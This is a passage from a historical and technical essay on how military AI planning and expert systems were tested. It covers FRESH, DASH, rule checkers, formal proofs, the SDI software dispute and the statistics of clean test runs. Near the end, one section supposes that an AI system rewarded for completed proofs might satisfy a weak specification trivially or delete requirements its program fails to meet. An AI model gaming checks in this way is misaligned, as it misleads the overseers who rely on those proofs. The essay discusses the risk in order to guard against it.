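Secrecy also made development difficult. The Carnegie Mellon University researchers developing the software had no security clearances and did not want them, so they could not see the Navy's rules and facts. They had to guess what kind of information the program would need and test the program on data they had made up. Twice a year they sent a new version to a naval laboratory in San Diego, which added the real rules and facts. The laboratory removed all the secret material before sending the software back, so the researchers could not see how the Navy had used it.

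The Good Science Project describes this as a minor drawback given the help of excellent researchers, and notes that naval staff made long visits to Pittsburgh to exchange information. The arrangement let the researchers build working software, but it was a poor way to find out what they had misunderstood. People who invent test data tend to include only the difficulties they have thought of. A researcher in Pittsburgh would have had little reason to invent a record listing a radar that the destroyer did not carry.

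The naval laboratory could have reduced the problem without revealing secrets. Its staff could have replaced real ship names and weapon ranges with false ones while keeping the gaps and contradictions in the records. They could also have told the researchers how often officers rejected the program's advice and, in general terms, why.

### The Army's AirLand program

DARPA later added a planning system for the Army, which took its name from the AirLand Battle doctrine for fighting in Europe. It was meant to help the staff of a corps, a formation of several divisions, to plan troop movements and artillery fire. The main target was to reduce the preparation of a battle plan from three days to two hours, a saving of 97 percent:

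- Three days is 72 hours.
- Two hours is 2 ÷ 72 = 2.8 percent of that time.

This target was much clearer than the one DARPA had set for the quality of naval advice, but a bad plan could meet it as easily as a good one.

The Army had shown little interest in the Autonomous Land Vehicle, but in 1985 it agreed to share the cost of the planning system. Groups at Fort Leavenworth, Fort Sill and other bases collected knowledge from officers and tried out early versions. Roland and Shiman report that an infantry division in Washington State gave one experimental program, ANALYST, enthusiastic reviews. DARPA expected to hand the whole effort to the Army by 1990. The Army's willingness to pay is good evidence that its officers found the software promising, but not that it helped them win more exercises.

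A related program planned air missions for NATO in central Europe. *Tactical Expert Mission Planner (TEMPLAR)*, its final report (Siaka, Press and Lipinski, 1990), states that the aim was to prove that artificial intelligence could be applied to the problem on a large scale. A program can do that without planning missions better than people already do.

DART continued this line of work. Starting in 1991, military staffs used it to plan deployments, arranging transport so that people and equipment would arrive when commanders needed them. Some errors in a plan are easy to spot, such as a unit with no ship or aircraft. Checking for these errors does not establish whether commanders chose the right units to send.

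### Was the task simply easier?

FRESH may have succeeded because it had an easy job. The land vehicle had to recognize a road in changing light, while FRESH received numbers and short reports. It ran in an office with plenty of room for computers, and it could take ten minutes to answer without causing an accident. An officer also reviewed every recommendation before a ship moved.

Work on the same problem in the Atlantic Fleet supports this view. Brown, Goodman and Wood (1990), in *Annual Scheduling of Atlantic Fleet Naval Combatants*, automated a substantial part of ship scheduling with an optimization model. Such a model chooses one schedule for each ship from a list of candidates, so that together they meet the fleet's commitments as well as possible, and it doesn't need to imitate an officer's reasoning to do this. Some of the work that looked like expert judgment at Pearl Harbor was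 therefore a large but well-defined calculation.

Wilkins, a leading researcher on planning software, wrote in *Can AI Planners Solve Practical Problems?* (1990) that he knew of no earlier planning system that had made a significant impact on a practical problem. He was writing about programs that work out a sequence of actions to reach a goal. FRESH mostly ranked ships for a mission that someone had already chosen, so he could be right even if the Navy found FRESH useful.

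The easier task probably explains most of the difference in performance. The software on the *Carl Vinson* was also developed closely with its users, but it had a harder and more urgent job and could not do it fast enough.

However, the Navy learned so much about the faults in FRESH because its staff used the program on real ships over many months, not because the task was easy. Choosing a task that the staff already did every day was also partly good specification.

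### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The US Air Force now runs similar comparisons in its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) experiments, which give military personnel and software the same battle management problems. Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement* covered the second experiment, held over two weeks in Las Vegas in August 2025. The software produced recommendations in less than 10 seconds and created 30 times more options than teams of people working alone.

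A larger number of options is useful only if a commander can tell the good ones from the bad. Royal Australian Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy* summarized the recommendations as "comparably accurate". The U.S. Department of War, the Pentagon's new name for itself, reported that in one case 70 percent were valid. Suppose that a team of officers suggests 3 options and the software suggests 90, and that 70 percent are valid in both cases:

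- The officers produce about 1 invalid option (3 × 0.3 = 0.9).
- The software produces 27 invalid options (90 × 0.3 = 27).

The accuracy is the same, but the commander now has to find and reject 27 bad options instead of one. If each one takes a minute, the checking takes far longer than the 10 seconds the software needed to produce them.

The same experiment showed the value of letting users and developers work side by side. The Department of War said a single change to the algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90 percent. The officers at Pearl Harbor found the same kind of correctable fault in FRESH. The developers would need to try the revised software on new problems to confirm the improvement, because a change that fixes known errors can cause others.

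In a press release, an Air Force colonel said the experiment had proved that cooperation between people and machines was "no longer theoretical". A few days later, another official gave a more cautious account at a conference. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* noted the contrast. A hallucination is a false statement that an AI model presents as true. In a battle plan, it could refer to an aircraft or weapon that does not exist.

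The U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that in the third experiment, DASH 3, the software needed less than a minute to draw up courses of action that accounted for risk, fuel, timing and routes, while people typically needed about 19 minutes. The organizers reported that judges considered 48 percent of the human plans viable and tactically valid, compared with 97 percent for the best software.

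This evidence is stronger than the evidence for FRESH because it includes the share of usable plans as well as the time. But the 97 percent is for the best of the machine solutions, while the 48 percent is for the people's plans in general. If five programs scored 97, 80, 70, 60 and 43 percent, their average would be 70 percent, and their advantage over people would be 22 percentage points instead of 49. A fair comparison would be between the average program and the average team, or between the best program and the best team.

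The officers' low score also needs an explanation. If more than half of trained officers' plans are normally unusable, the Air Force has a serious problem with or without software. But the officers may have been working under unusual time pressure or with unfamiliar tools, and could normally do much better. It would also help to know whether the judges could tell which plans came from the software.

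Breaking Defense (2026) contrasted these results with other recent Air Force tests in which planning software made subtle errors. The experiment's director said his team had not observed any hallucinations in DASH 3. That is encouraging, but subtle errors are easy to miss. A plan can look sensible to a general reviewer and still fail because one aircraft cannot carry its assigned weapon. A specialist would have to check every such detail before the absence of observed errors meant much.

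The Pentagon's best-known rules on autonomy apply to weapons, not to advice from planning software. In January 2023 it reissued its directive on autonomous weapon systems, which called for rigorous verification and validation and for realistic testing against opponents who adapt. DARPA's 1983 radar would not have met the requirement for testing against adaptive opponents. Planning software does not fire weapons, but a commander with only a minute to choose may depend on it almost as heavily as on an autonomous weapon.

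Speed is still much easier to measure than judgment. Anyone with a clock can confirm that a plan took less than a minute, but the share of viable plans depends on who judges them and how strictly. Viability is also a low standard, since a workable plan can still lose more aircraft than necessary. To compare the quality of the plans, the Air Force could play out both sets in a simulator, against officers who are free to respond as a real enemy would, and count the losses on each side.

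## Logical checks, proofs and the arithmetic of testing

The officers at Pearl Harbor found faults in their planning software by using it, which took months and depended on somebody noticing them. A computer can find some faults in an expert system before anyone uses it, by treating the knowledge base as a set of logical statements and looking for rules that contradict or duplicate one another. In the 1980s some researchers hoped to go further and prove mathematically that a program would always meet its specification.

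### How a program checks rules

Rushby (1988), in *Quality Measures and Assurance for AI Software*, reviewed such tools for NASA. One of them, CHECK, worked with a Lockheed toolkit for building expert systems. It looked for problems like these, shown here with invented examples about fuel:

| Problem | Example |
|---|---|
| Redundant rules | "If fuel is low, warn the pilot" and "If fuel is low, warn the pilot and dim the other displays" |
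| Conflicting rules | "If the valve is stuck, use the right tank" and "If the valve is stuck, do not use the right tank" |
| Subsumed rule | "If fuel is low, warn the pilot" makes "If fuel is low and it is night, warn the pilot" unnecessary |
| Circular rules | "If the valve is stuck, the pump is overloaded" and "If the pump is overloaded, the valve is stuck" |
| Unreachable conclusion | A rule concludes that the fuel is cold, but no other rule uses this and the pilot never sees it |
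| Dead-end condition | A rule needs the fuel's temperature, which no sensor measures and no other rule works out |

Most of this takes only careful comparison. The program finds a subsumed rule by checking whether one rule's conditions include all of another's and whether both reach the same conclusion. It finds a circle by listing which rules use each conclusion and following the links to see if they lead back to the start.

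An earlier checker, for a medical expert system called ONCOCIN, also looked for missing rules. It listed every combination of the values mentioned in the rules' conditions and reported any that no rule covered. Three yes-or-no conditions, for example, give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. Another program, TEIRESIAS, looked for patterns in the existing rules. If every rule about two particular symptoms also mentioned the patient's age, and a doctor added one that did not, the program asked whether to include age.

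Comparing rules in pairs misses some contradictions. Rushby demonstrated this with abstract letters, but the same structure could describe a fighter aircraft:

1. If fuel is low or the engine is damaged, then the aircraft must save fuel.
2. If the engine is damaged or a missile is approaching, then the aircraft is under attack.
3. If the aircraft must save fuel, then reduce thrust.
4. If the aircraft is under attack, then do not reduce thrust.

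No two of these rules have the same condition and opposite conclusions. But when the engine is damaged, rules 1 and 3 call for less thrust, while rules 2 and 4 forbid it.

Bellman and Walter had developed a more thorough method. For each conclusion, it collects all the conditions that can lead to it. It then checks, for each pair of incompatible conclusions, whether the conditions for both can be true at once. In the example, engine damage satisfies both sets of conditions, and so does low fuel together with an approaching missile.

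Similar logic can find gaps in a set of rules. Rushby used a theorem prover, a program that searches for proofs, to test whether rules from Bellman and Walter's work covered every case. In one situation the rules dealt with readings above 6 and below 6, but not with a reading of exactly 6. After he changed "less than 6" to "6 or less", the prover confirmed in a couple of seconds that the rules covered every case. It could not determine whether 6 belonged with the lower readings, because that depends on what the number measures.

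### Four consistent rules and a leaking pipe

Even a perfect checker of this kind only compares rules with other rules. Consider an invented fuel-warning system with a flow sensor on the left tank and four rules:

1. If the sensor shows flow, then the usable fuel is the fuel in both tanks.
2. If the sensor shows no flow, then the usable fuel is the fuel in the right tank.
3. If the usable fuel is less than the flight home requires, then show "Divert to a closer airfield".
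4. If the usable fuel is at least what the flight home requires, then show "Enough fuel to return".

The rules pass every check. No two have the same condition, and none contradicts or repeats another. The reasoning runs from the sensor to the usable fuel to the message, so it cannot be circular. Every conclusion is either used by another rule or shown to the pilot. The sensor shows either flow or no flow, and the fuel is either sufficient or not, so exactly one message appears in every case.

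Now suppose that each tank holds 1,000 kilograms and that the flight home takes 30 minutes and burns 1,400. The sensor shows normal flow, and the pilot sees "Enough fuel to return". But a pipe between the tanks and the engine has cracked and is spilling 30 kilograms a minute:

- Fuel lost on the way home: 30 × 30 = 900 kilograms.
- Fuel that reaches the engine: 2,000 − 900 = 1,100 kilograms.
- Shortfall: 1,400 − 1,100 = 300 kilograms.

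The message stays on the screen until the leak has used up the spare 600 kilograms, which takes 20 minutes. By then the aircraft may be far past the closer airfield.

No rule mentions leaks, so the rules cannot contradict one another about them. Listing all combinations of conditions would not help either, because the list contains only conditions already used in the rules. An engineer who thought of leaks could add a rule comparing the falling fuel level with the engine's consumption, but nothing in the checker's report would suggest the idea.

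Rouse and Hammer called this the difference between internal and external evaluation. A knowledge base has to be consistent, but it also has to fit the people, machines and organizations around it. Rouse and Hammer found display faults in the Pilot's Associate by asking a pilot to watch it.

Checkers found real mistakes. Rushby describes two expert systems that diagnosed faults in a satellite's electrical power supply. The developers had written the first system's 110 rules by hand. A checker found seven problems in them, and the system diagnosed only 10 of 14 simulated faults. A computer had generated the second system from a model of how the power supply worked. It had 75 rules and took half as long to develop. The checker found no problems in it, and it diagnosed all 14 faults.

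Rushby took the result as a warning about handwritten rules. He asked how many deeper problems remained if such crude tools had found some. He also saw an advantage in examining the model itself, which is easier to understand than a long list of separate rules. An engineer who knows the power supply, for example, can notice that a model of it is missing a battery.

### Stated requirements and real ones

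Rushby saw a more basic problem in the lack of precise requirements for most AI software, which meant that users might not recognize a wrong answer. A mistaken engine diagnosis, for example, could look reasonable until a mechanic took the engine apart. He quoted two other specialists, Green and Keyes, on the resulting vicious circle, in which nobody demanded verification and validation of expert systems because nobody knew how to do them, and so nobody learned how.

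Written requirements could be wrong too. In *Verification and Validation of AI Software*, a guide for the Air Force's Rome Laboratory, Riemenschneider, Linden and colleagues (1992) distinguished stated requirements from real ones. They worked at Advanced Decision Systems, which had written planning software for the Autonomous Land Vehicle. They thought that showing a system meets its stated requirements was a very weak form of validation, because people easily make mistakes when writing down what they need. If the system solves the user's problem, an error in the requirements document only means that someone should correct the document.

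They still wanted knowledge bases to be consistent, because a program can derive anything from a contradiction. Suppose a knowledge base contains both "the valve is stuck" and "the valve is not stuck". The first statement logically implies that either the valve is stuck or the aircraft is a submarine. The second statement rules out the stuck valve, so it logically follows that the aircraft is a submarine.

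If-then rules that trigger actions caused additional trouble. Adding a true statement to a set of true logical statements cannot make an earlier conclusion false, but an action can change data that other rules rely on, so rules that work separately can fail together. Riemenschneider and colleagues advised against such rules for developers who had a definite specification and needed strong assurance. They saw no substitute for extensive testing when checking a large body of knowledge.

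Developers of large AI systems had similar experiences. Johns (1993), in *Proceedings of the Association for Computing Machinery Special Interest Group for Ada*, summarized a June 1992 workshop. AI applications normally had no well-defined requirements, so developers wrote prototypes to discover them. On one 70,000-line program, this prototyping took two-thirds of the time and labor.

### Proving that a limit holds

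Rushby thought a proof could be valuable even when nobody could specify the best answer. SRI, where he worked, had developed a program that planned how to load army equipment into transport aircraft. The best plan was hard to define, but every acceptable plan had to keep the aircraft balanced while its crew moved and dropped heavy equipment in flight. A second program could check each plan for balance, or a proof could establish that every plan the software would ever produce met this requirement.

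He illustrated the method with a toy expert system for packing groceries. A bag may break at 30 pounds. The rules allow up to 6 large items, 12 medium ones or 24 small ones in a bag. The heaviest large item weighs 4 pounds, and the heaviest medium and small items weigh 2 pounds each. With six products, testing every possible order of up to 100 items would take about 8 × 10⁷⁷ tests.

A proof needs only two steps. An empty bag is safe, and if no rule can turn a safe bag into an unsafe one, then every bag is safe. That leaves three rules to examine:

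- **Large items:** a bag holds at most 6 × 4 = 24 pounds, which is safe.
- **Medium items:** a bag holds at most 12 × 2 = 24 pounds, which is safe.
- **Small items:** a bag with 14 items can weigh 28 pounds and is not yet full, so the rule allows another. That makes 15 × 2 = 30 pounds, and the bag may break.

The failed proof shows which rule needs changing. This is far more efficient than waiting for a test with 15 heavy small items. But the result depends on the weights. If the store starts selling 6-pound melons as large items, five of them can break a bag, even though the rule for large items has not changed and the proof contains no mistake.

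### The dispute over missile-defense software

The most famous argument about the limits of proof and testing concerned the software for the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's missile-defense program. In June 1985, the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel that advised the program on computing. *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) explains his reasons in eight short essays. He did not oppose military research, and he had begun the Navy project that produced Heninger's exact requirements for the A-7 aircraft.

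Programmers of missile-defense software have to make assumptions about the enemy's weapons to decide how the software should recognize a target, how often it should take measurements and how it should filter out noise. But the Soviet Union could conceal the characteristics of its missiles and decoys, and could change some of them on the day of an attack. Parnas expected "subtle but fatal errors" to result.

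Nobody could test the whole system realistically, since that would take a large nuclear attack. Parnas wrote that no large software system had ever gone into service without extensive testing under realistic conditions. Even a minor change to a military aircraft's software required tests on the ground and in flight, and errors still appeared in battle.

Engineers normally correct such errors during use. Programmers traveled to Navy ships by helicopter, and trucks that carried computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls. Missile defense would leave no time for this. *A Framework for Understanding the Strategic Defense Initiatives' Software Debates*, Adams's 1990 master's thesis, gives the flight time of a Soviet missile as about 30 minutes.

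An attack would also destroy some of the sensors, computers and communication links, and nobody could predict which. Parnas had seen software keep working after partial failures only when engineers could predict the likely failures from experience, failures were rare and independent, the system had spare capacity, and a missed deadline did no lasting harm. He thought none of these conditions would hold.

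Parnas did not expect proofs to solve the problem. The programs he had seen proved correct were well under 500 lines long, while a 1983 study that Adams cites estimated that missile defense would need 10 million lines, more than 20,000 times as many. The need for a specification was a larger obstacle, because nobody knew enough about the enemy to write a trustworthy one. Even if he had such a proof, Parnas said, he would not know what it meant.

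He found expert systems even less promising. He argued that the rules people give in interviews are inconsistent, incomplete and inaccurate. Developers then add a rule whenever they find a case that the existing rules do not cover, until nobody can predict when the program will fail. He also doubted that any human could reliably tell warheads from decoys in flight, in which case the developers would have no expert to interview. This last objection also applies to modern programs that learn from examples, because they still need examples with the right answers attached.

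Parnas concluded that nobody could ever be confident that the system would work. This is weaker than saying it would fail, since software that nobody can test may still work the first time. But a government cannot safely rely on a system without knowing in advance that it will work. DARPA had cited an enemy's unexpected tactic against a radar as a reason to build machines that adapt, whereas Parnas saw the same uncertainty about the enemy as a reason not to trust them.

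### The defenders' replies

Danny Cohen chaired the Eastport Study Group, an official panel on the project's computing. According to Adams, Cohen considered any progress toward a missile defense a major accomplishment, while Parnas took literally Reagan's call to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The government intended the first phase to make Soviet planners less confident that an attack would succeed.

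This was a disagreement about the specification. A defense that stops 60 of 100 warheads fails if the requirement is to make missiles useless, but it may be good enough to discourage an attack. Cohen's lower standard is more realistic and easier to meet, but it is still hard to test, because without a realistic test nobody can tell whether the defense would stop 60 warheads or 6.

The Eastport group also criticized plans for a tightly coordinated system and proposed a decentralized one, in which groups of sensors and weapons would fight largely on their own and exchange little information. Programmers could then write smaller programs, engineers could test each group separately, and the loss of one group would not disable the others. This design addresses much of the objection about size. It also addresses part of the objection about damage, because the groups do not all depend on the same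 computers and links.

Several separate defenses can be much better than one, provided that their failures are independent. Suppose that 1,000 warheads have to pass three groups, each of which misses 20 percent of the warheads that reach it:

- If the misses are independent, 1,000 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 8 warheads get through.
- If all three groups make the same mistake about the same 200 warheads, 200 get through.

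Programmers who share a wrong assumption about Soviet decoys could easily cause the second result. Decentralization helps against computer failures and damage to part of the system, but much less against a shared mistake about the enemy.

Adams reports that the group wanted to address the testing problem with simulation facilities that could model both the defense and possible attacks. Engineers would gradually replace the simulated parts with real hardware and software, a technique they called "in-line" testing. In-line testing finds many faults early, when they are cheap to correct, but the simulated attacks can include only decoys that somebody has thought of.

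The two sides did agree on some practical matters, including, according to Adams, the need to choose a specific design before developing the software and to have a national test bed. A test bed can reveal that a design does not work, so even someone who doubts that it can ever justify full confidence can want one.

### The 1960 moonrise and the meaning of a proof

On October 5, 1960, a new American warning station in Greenland reported a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The officers assessing the threat doubted the report, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals, which its designers had not anticipated.

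Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, asked whether a proof that the software was correct would have prevented the false alarm. His answer was no, and his explanation applies to every computer system that acts in the world:

1. Designers begin with a model, a simplified picture of the world that leaves most things out. The station's designers left out the effect of the moon.
2. They write a specification in terms of the model, such as which radar echoes should cause an alarm.
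3. Programmers write the program in the same terms.
4. A proof shows that any system that follows the program will meet the specification.

None of these steps compares the model with the world. The proof shows only that two descriptions agree, so Smith proposed that computer scientists call the result "relative consistency" instead of "correctness".

The two descriptions can agree and both be wrong. In his example, a programmer wants to factor a number C, which means finding two smaller numbers whose product is C. The specification requires numbers A and B such that A × B = C. The programmer proves that the program meets it and then tries 14, expecting 2 and 7. The program returns 1 and 14. The proof was valid, but the programmer had forgotten to exclude 1 in the specification. Once 1 is excluded, the next version might return −1 and −14.

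According to Smith, a simulation has the same limitation because people build it from a model too. If they leave out the moon, the simulation will have no moonrise. Only real-world use tests the model itself. He still valued proofs, because trying to construct one forces people to state their assumptions and often exposes careless thinking.

Some computer scientists wanted much more proof and much less testing. In *Debug Proofs Instead of Programs*, John McCarthy (1985) compared testing a program on examples to checking a theorem by substituting numbers, and called it a "mathematical disgrace" that people still did this. He was right about checking programs against their specifications, because a proof can cover millions of possible inputs and a thousand successful examples cannot. Smith's objection was instead about whether the specification fits the world.

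The philosopher Fetzer argued that no proof can guarantee how a physical machine will behave. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, defended proofs about the physical world by comparing them with physics. Newton stated three laws of motion and proved propositions from them. These were theorems about a mathematical model, but people could use the model to make predictions and check them. The possibility that the world will behave differently tomorrow affects physics as much as computing.

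This defense of proofs works well when people can make the necessary observations. The moon rises regularly, so the operators in Greenland soon discovered what the model lacked. But people might not learn how a secret Soviet decoy behaves until a war.

### How many clean runs are enough?

Testing can measure how often a system fails even when nobody understands how it works, but it takes many trials. Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial, independently of the other trials. The chance of n successes in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ.

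The failure rate is implausibly high if it would make a clean series very unlikely. Statisticians often draw the line at 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p. The equation then becomes n × p ≈ 3, so:

p ≈ 3/n

This value is a 95 percent upper bound. If the true failure rate were higher, a clean series of n trials would happen less than one time in 20. The exact equation gives these results:

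| Clean runs | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 14 | 19 percent |
| 60 | 4.9 percent |
| 300 | 1 percent |
| 3,000 | 0.1 percent |

The satellite system that diagnosed all 14 simulated faults might still have missed almost a fifth of other faults of the same kind. Even if all 60 of the Autonomous Land Vehicle's full practice runs in 1986 had succeeded, a failure rate of about 1 in 20 would still have been plausible. Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs without a failure.

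One failure in the series raises that number to about 4,740. Engineers will usually want to correct the fault instead, but that changes the system, so they have to start counting again. Adams cites estimates that correcting one software error introduces another 5 to 50 percent of the time.

The arithmetic also depends on test conditions matching conditions in use. Rushby defined software reliability as the probability of running without failure for a given time under given circumstances. In his example, the same text editor has a 97 percent chance of running for eight hours without failure when a secretary uses it, but only an 83 percent chance when a hacker does.

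An enemy deliberately breaks the assumption. Suppose a radar fails against 5 of 10,000 possible attack formations. If testers choose formations at random, the failure rate is 0.05 percent, and the radar has about a 22 percent chance (0.9995³⁰⁰⁰) of completing 3,000 tests without a failure. If it does, the testers correctly conclude that it fails in less than 0.1 percent of random attacks.

The tests measured the share of formations that defeat the radar, but the enemy does not choose formations at random. Pilots who discover one of the five can use it in every attack, and the radar will fail each time. The aircraft in DARPA's story did something like this. The radar's value in war therefore depends on whether the enemy can find one of those formations.

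A better test would give skilled opponents a copy of the radar and several months to defeat it. If they failed, that would be useful evidence that its weaknesses are hard to find, but it would not give a failure rate, because a different team might try an idea the first had missed.

### When AI writes the proofs

Parnas's objections to proofs included two about size: people and computers in 1985 could prove only small programs correct, and he distrusted long proofs that only their author had read. Neither objection involved an enemy, and AI has greatly weakened both. AI systems now write very large proofs that a computer can check step by step, so nobody has to read a whole proof to know that it is valid. This is close to what McCarthy had wanted.

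People still have to read the specification. The blogger egdaylight quotes Nancy Leveson, a specialist in software safety, as writing that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements". If she is right, proving many more programs correct may prevent fewer accidents than expected, because most of the dangerous mistakes would be in the requirements, which are assumed to be right in such proofs.

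AI could add to such mistakes. One of the simplest ways to satisfy the first specification in Smith's factoring example is to return 1 and the original number. A system rewarded for every completed proof could easily produce that program, and the proof checker would correctly accept it.

Smith also observed that people who try to prove a program correct almost always have to adjust both the program and the specification before the two match. An AI system that writes both can make these changes much faster than a person can review them. It might remove a requirement because the program does not meet it. To prevent this, someone other than the program's author should control the specification, and any change to it should require approval.

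Engineers can also test a specification by trying answers that they know to be wrong. For the number 14, the two versions in the factoring example give these results:

| Proposed answer | Should it pass? | Meets A × B = 14 | Meets it with 1 excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 7 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 and 5 | No | No | No |
| 1 and 14 | No | Yes | No |
| −1 and −14 | No | Yes | Yes |

Each wrong answer that passes exposes an omission in the specification. Correct cases need testing too. If the programmer excludes negative numbers as well, no answer is possible for a prime such as 13, so the specification has to state what the program should do with primes. None of these tests requires a program or a proof, so people can run them before an AI system writes either. Like other tests, though, they depend on someone thinking of the wrong answers to try.

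Inexpensive proofs are probably most useful in machine judgment for limits like the balance of a loaded aircraft. A present-day AI model that proposes loading plans has no list of if-then rules for a checker to compare. But engineers can put a small conventional program between the model and the loading crew to reject any plan that would unbalance the aircraft. The engineers or another AI system can prove that this program never approves a plan outside the limits, whatever the model proposes.

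Such a proof would cover plans that nobody had tested, including ones an enemy had tricked the model into proposing. But it would still depend on people entering the correct weights. If the records list a 15-ton vehicle at 10 tons, the program can approve a plan that unbalances the aircraft, even though its proof is valid.

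## How participants and historians explained the shortfalls

Sheila Banks and Carl Lizza ran the Pilot's Associate for the US Air Force, as chief engineer and program manager respectively. In 1991 they said it had been held back because some of the technology the design needed did not exist and because engineers lacked techniques for verifying and validating expert systems. Historians, later DARPA officials and early critics gave other reasons for the shortfalls of the 1980s programs. Each of them saw a different part of the work, and most had some reason to prefer one explanation.

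### Missing technology and missing ways to test it

Banks and Lizza published their account a year before the final demonstration. In a passage reprinted by the Good Science Project, they listed three areas in which research had not gone far enough: reasoning about uncertainty, modeling pilots, and tools for building the software. For example, uncertainty arises when sensor data indicate a 60 percent chance that an approaching aircraft is hostile and the software has to choose what to advise. DARPA had wanted its applications to advance research, so Banks and Lizza presented these gaps partly as a sign that the program was working as DARPA intended.

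The project managers who blamed "nonexistent technology" were well placed to know which parts of the software did not work. But they were also Air Force officers writing about their own program while it still needed support, and their explanation put the blame outside the program. It is still plausible, since even a simple action like raising the landing gear could fit several plans.

Their complaint about testing is harder to accept as it stands. Gilstrap writes in *Validation and Verification of Expert Systems* that developers often built expert systems as a series of prototypes without written requirements, and that nobody can verify or validate a system without them. The Air Force had left detailed requirements out of its statement of work, so better testing techniques alone would not have helped much.

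Banks and Lizza have some independent support. Kelley, Hamilton and Culbert, who worked at IBM and NASA, surveyed or interviewed developers from sixty expert system projects about the difficulties of checking such programs. They warned that the space station's verification and validation requirements, which reflected the latest practice in software engineering, might still be insufficient for expert systems.

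The complaint applies to some kinds of check more than others. Nobody in 1991 could prove that a knowledge base contained every rule a pilot would need, and Gilstrap listed completeness among the special problems of expert systems. But comparing pilots with and without the assistant required no new technique. DARPA had proposed such a comparison in 1983, and the helicopter researchers later made one.

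Lizza gave a second explanation in an unpublished history that Roland and Shiman quote. He called the March 1988 demonstration "the pinnacle of the program" and complained that DARPA's order soon afterward to develop a low-risk product cost the team its freedom to "explore, create, postulate, and fail". Roland and Shiman attribute the order to politics, budget pressure, and a presidential commission's advice that DARPA develop prototypes for use in the field. Both of Lizza's explanations can be true, but the first, missing technology, calls for more research, while the second would have required DARPA to leave the team alone.

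### The failure to connect

Roland and Shiman concluded that Strategic Computing "failed for want of connection". They meant that researchers' programs did not fit together, that new technology seldom reached the applications, and that the program's leaders never agreed on a plan for combining the work. The historians counted at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme, none of which lasted long. Kahn and Cooper, who had disagreed about the plan from the start, both left DARPA in 1985.

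The contract dates support this explanation. University research was supposed to supply the Autonomous Land Vehicle with better vision, but DARPA hired Martin Marietta to build the vehicle in August 1984 and brought in many of the vision researchers later. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology got its vision contract in August 1985, three months after the vehicle's first demonstration, and General Electric, Honeywell and Columbia University joined only in 1986. Martin Marietta therefore had to begin with whatever it could buy.

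Even finished software was hard to transfer from the universities to Martin Marietta. The company's computers did not at first run Unix, the operating system that university researchers used, and the company had no connection to the ARPANET, the research network that preceded the internet, until at least late 1987. Researchers who wanted to try a program on the vehicle needed on-site help from engineers who were busy preparing for demonstrations.

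Ronald Ohlander, who managed DARPA's artificial intelligence research, drafted a remedy in 1985. One contractor in each field would combine the others' work into a general system and pass a new version to the applications about every two years. Carnegie Mellon took this role for vision. It found that other laboratories' software was hard to integrate and usually worked poorly outdoors, so it wrote its own. DARPA's manager considered making cooperation a condition of funding but decided against it.

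Carnegie Mellon's experience suggests that weak components contributed to the shortfalls, as did weak connections between them. A better manager could have fixed the incompatible computers, but not a program that failed outdoors. Roland and Shiman also report that much faster computers helped vision less than other fields. The machines could process the images, but researchers lacked methods for interpreting them reliably. Speech recognition, by contrast, met its targets, and a program for understanding typed English was soon in use at Pearl Harbor.

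Roland and Shiman largely concede the point at the end of their book. They contrast Strategic Computing with the Apollo spacecraft, whose managers had all the components in hand or within reach. DARPA was trying to coordinate components that nobody had invented yet, and the historians found it hard to see how this could have succeeded. Simple arithmetic shows the difficulty. Suppose a scout vehicle needs four new technologies, each with an even chance of working by the deadline and each independent of the others:

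0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625

The vehicle then has about a 6 percent chance of being ready. Roland and Shiman cite some estimates that up to 85 percent of DARPA's projects fail. An agency can accept such odds when its projects are separate, because a few successes can make up for the failures, but less easily when one machine needs several projects to succeed together.

The historians had less at stake than the program's managers, but they were not entirely detached. The DARPA official who canceled their contract feared that a favorable book would look like a whitewash and that a critical one would help the agency's enemies. Roland became a good friend of Clinton Kelly, the manager behind the land vehicle project, although the book is hard on it. Roland and Shiman could compare accounts from many offices, which no single participant could do. But they depended on interviews and incomplete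 files, which usually contain more about quarrels and budgets than about why software misread an image.

### Too little money or too few ideas?

Some insiders blamed budget cuts. Between January and July 1986, the annual budget of DARPA's main computing offices fell from $244.5 million to $169.4 million, a cut of 31 percent. The cuts slowed work on parallel computers.

Jacob Schwartz, who took over DARPA's computing office in 1987, thought that more money could not have solved the problem. He believed that artificial intelligence was possible in principle but that researchers lacked the basic ideas, and he compared trying to achieve it with existing methods to rowing to the moon. When Carnegie Mellon's researchers showed him figures for three years of progress in speech, navigation and language, he replied that he saw no new ideas.

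Schwartz had helped develop a parallel computer at New York University, and as office director he favored parallel computing over artificial intelligence. The researchers depended on the funding he controlled. He and the researchers may simply have been answering different questions, since a speech program can make fewer mistakes every year without any new principle behind the improvement.

The budget explanation is most convincing for the software on the *Carl Vinson*, which needed to run faster. It is less convincing for the land vehicle's vision, because Martin Marietta's engineers were already reporting trouble with shadows and low sun by the spring of 1986, before smaller budgets could have affected their software much.

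### Did the programs succeed by exposing gaps?

Ohlander expected that testing vision research on a real vehicle would expose its weaknesses and speed up progress in the field, even if the goal proved unattainable. The Good Science Project similarly argues that the Pilot's Associate did much of what DARPA wanted, because it showed researchers which problems they still had to solve.

Brachman, Gunning and Burke (2020) write in *DARPA's Impact on AI* that the 1980s land vehicle and Pilot's Associate programs "did not succeed" but set the stage for decades of work on separate problems such as vision and planning. DARPA tried again to combine these abilities in the 2000s, and the results included self-driving cars and the research project behind Apple's assistant, Siri. All three writers had worked in the DARPA office that set some of these later challenges, so they had reason to see the earlier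 failures as steps toward success.

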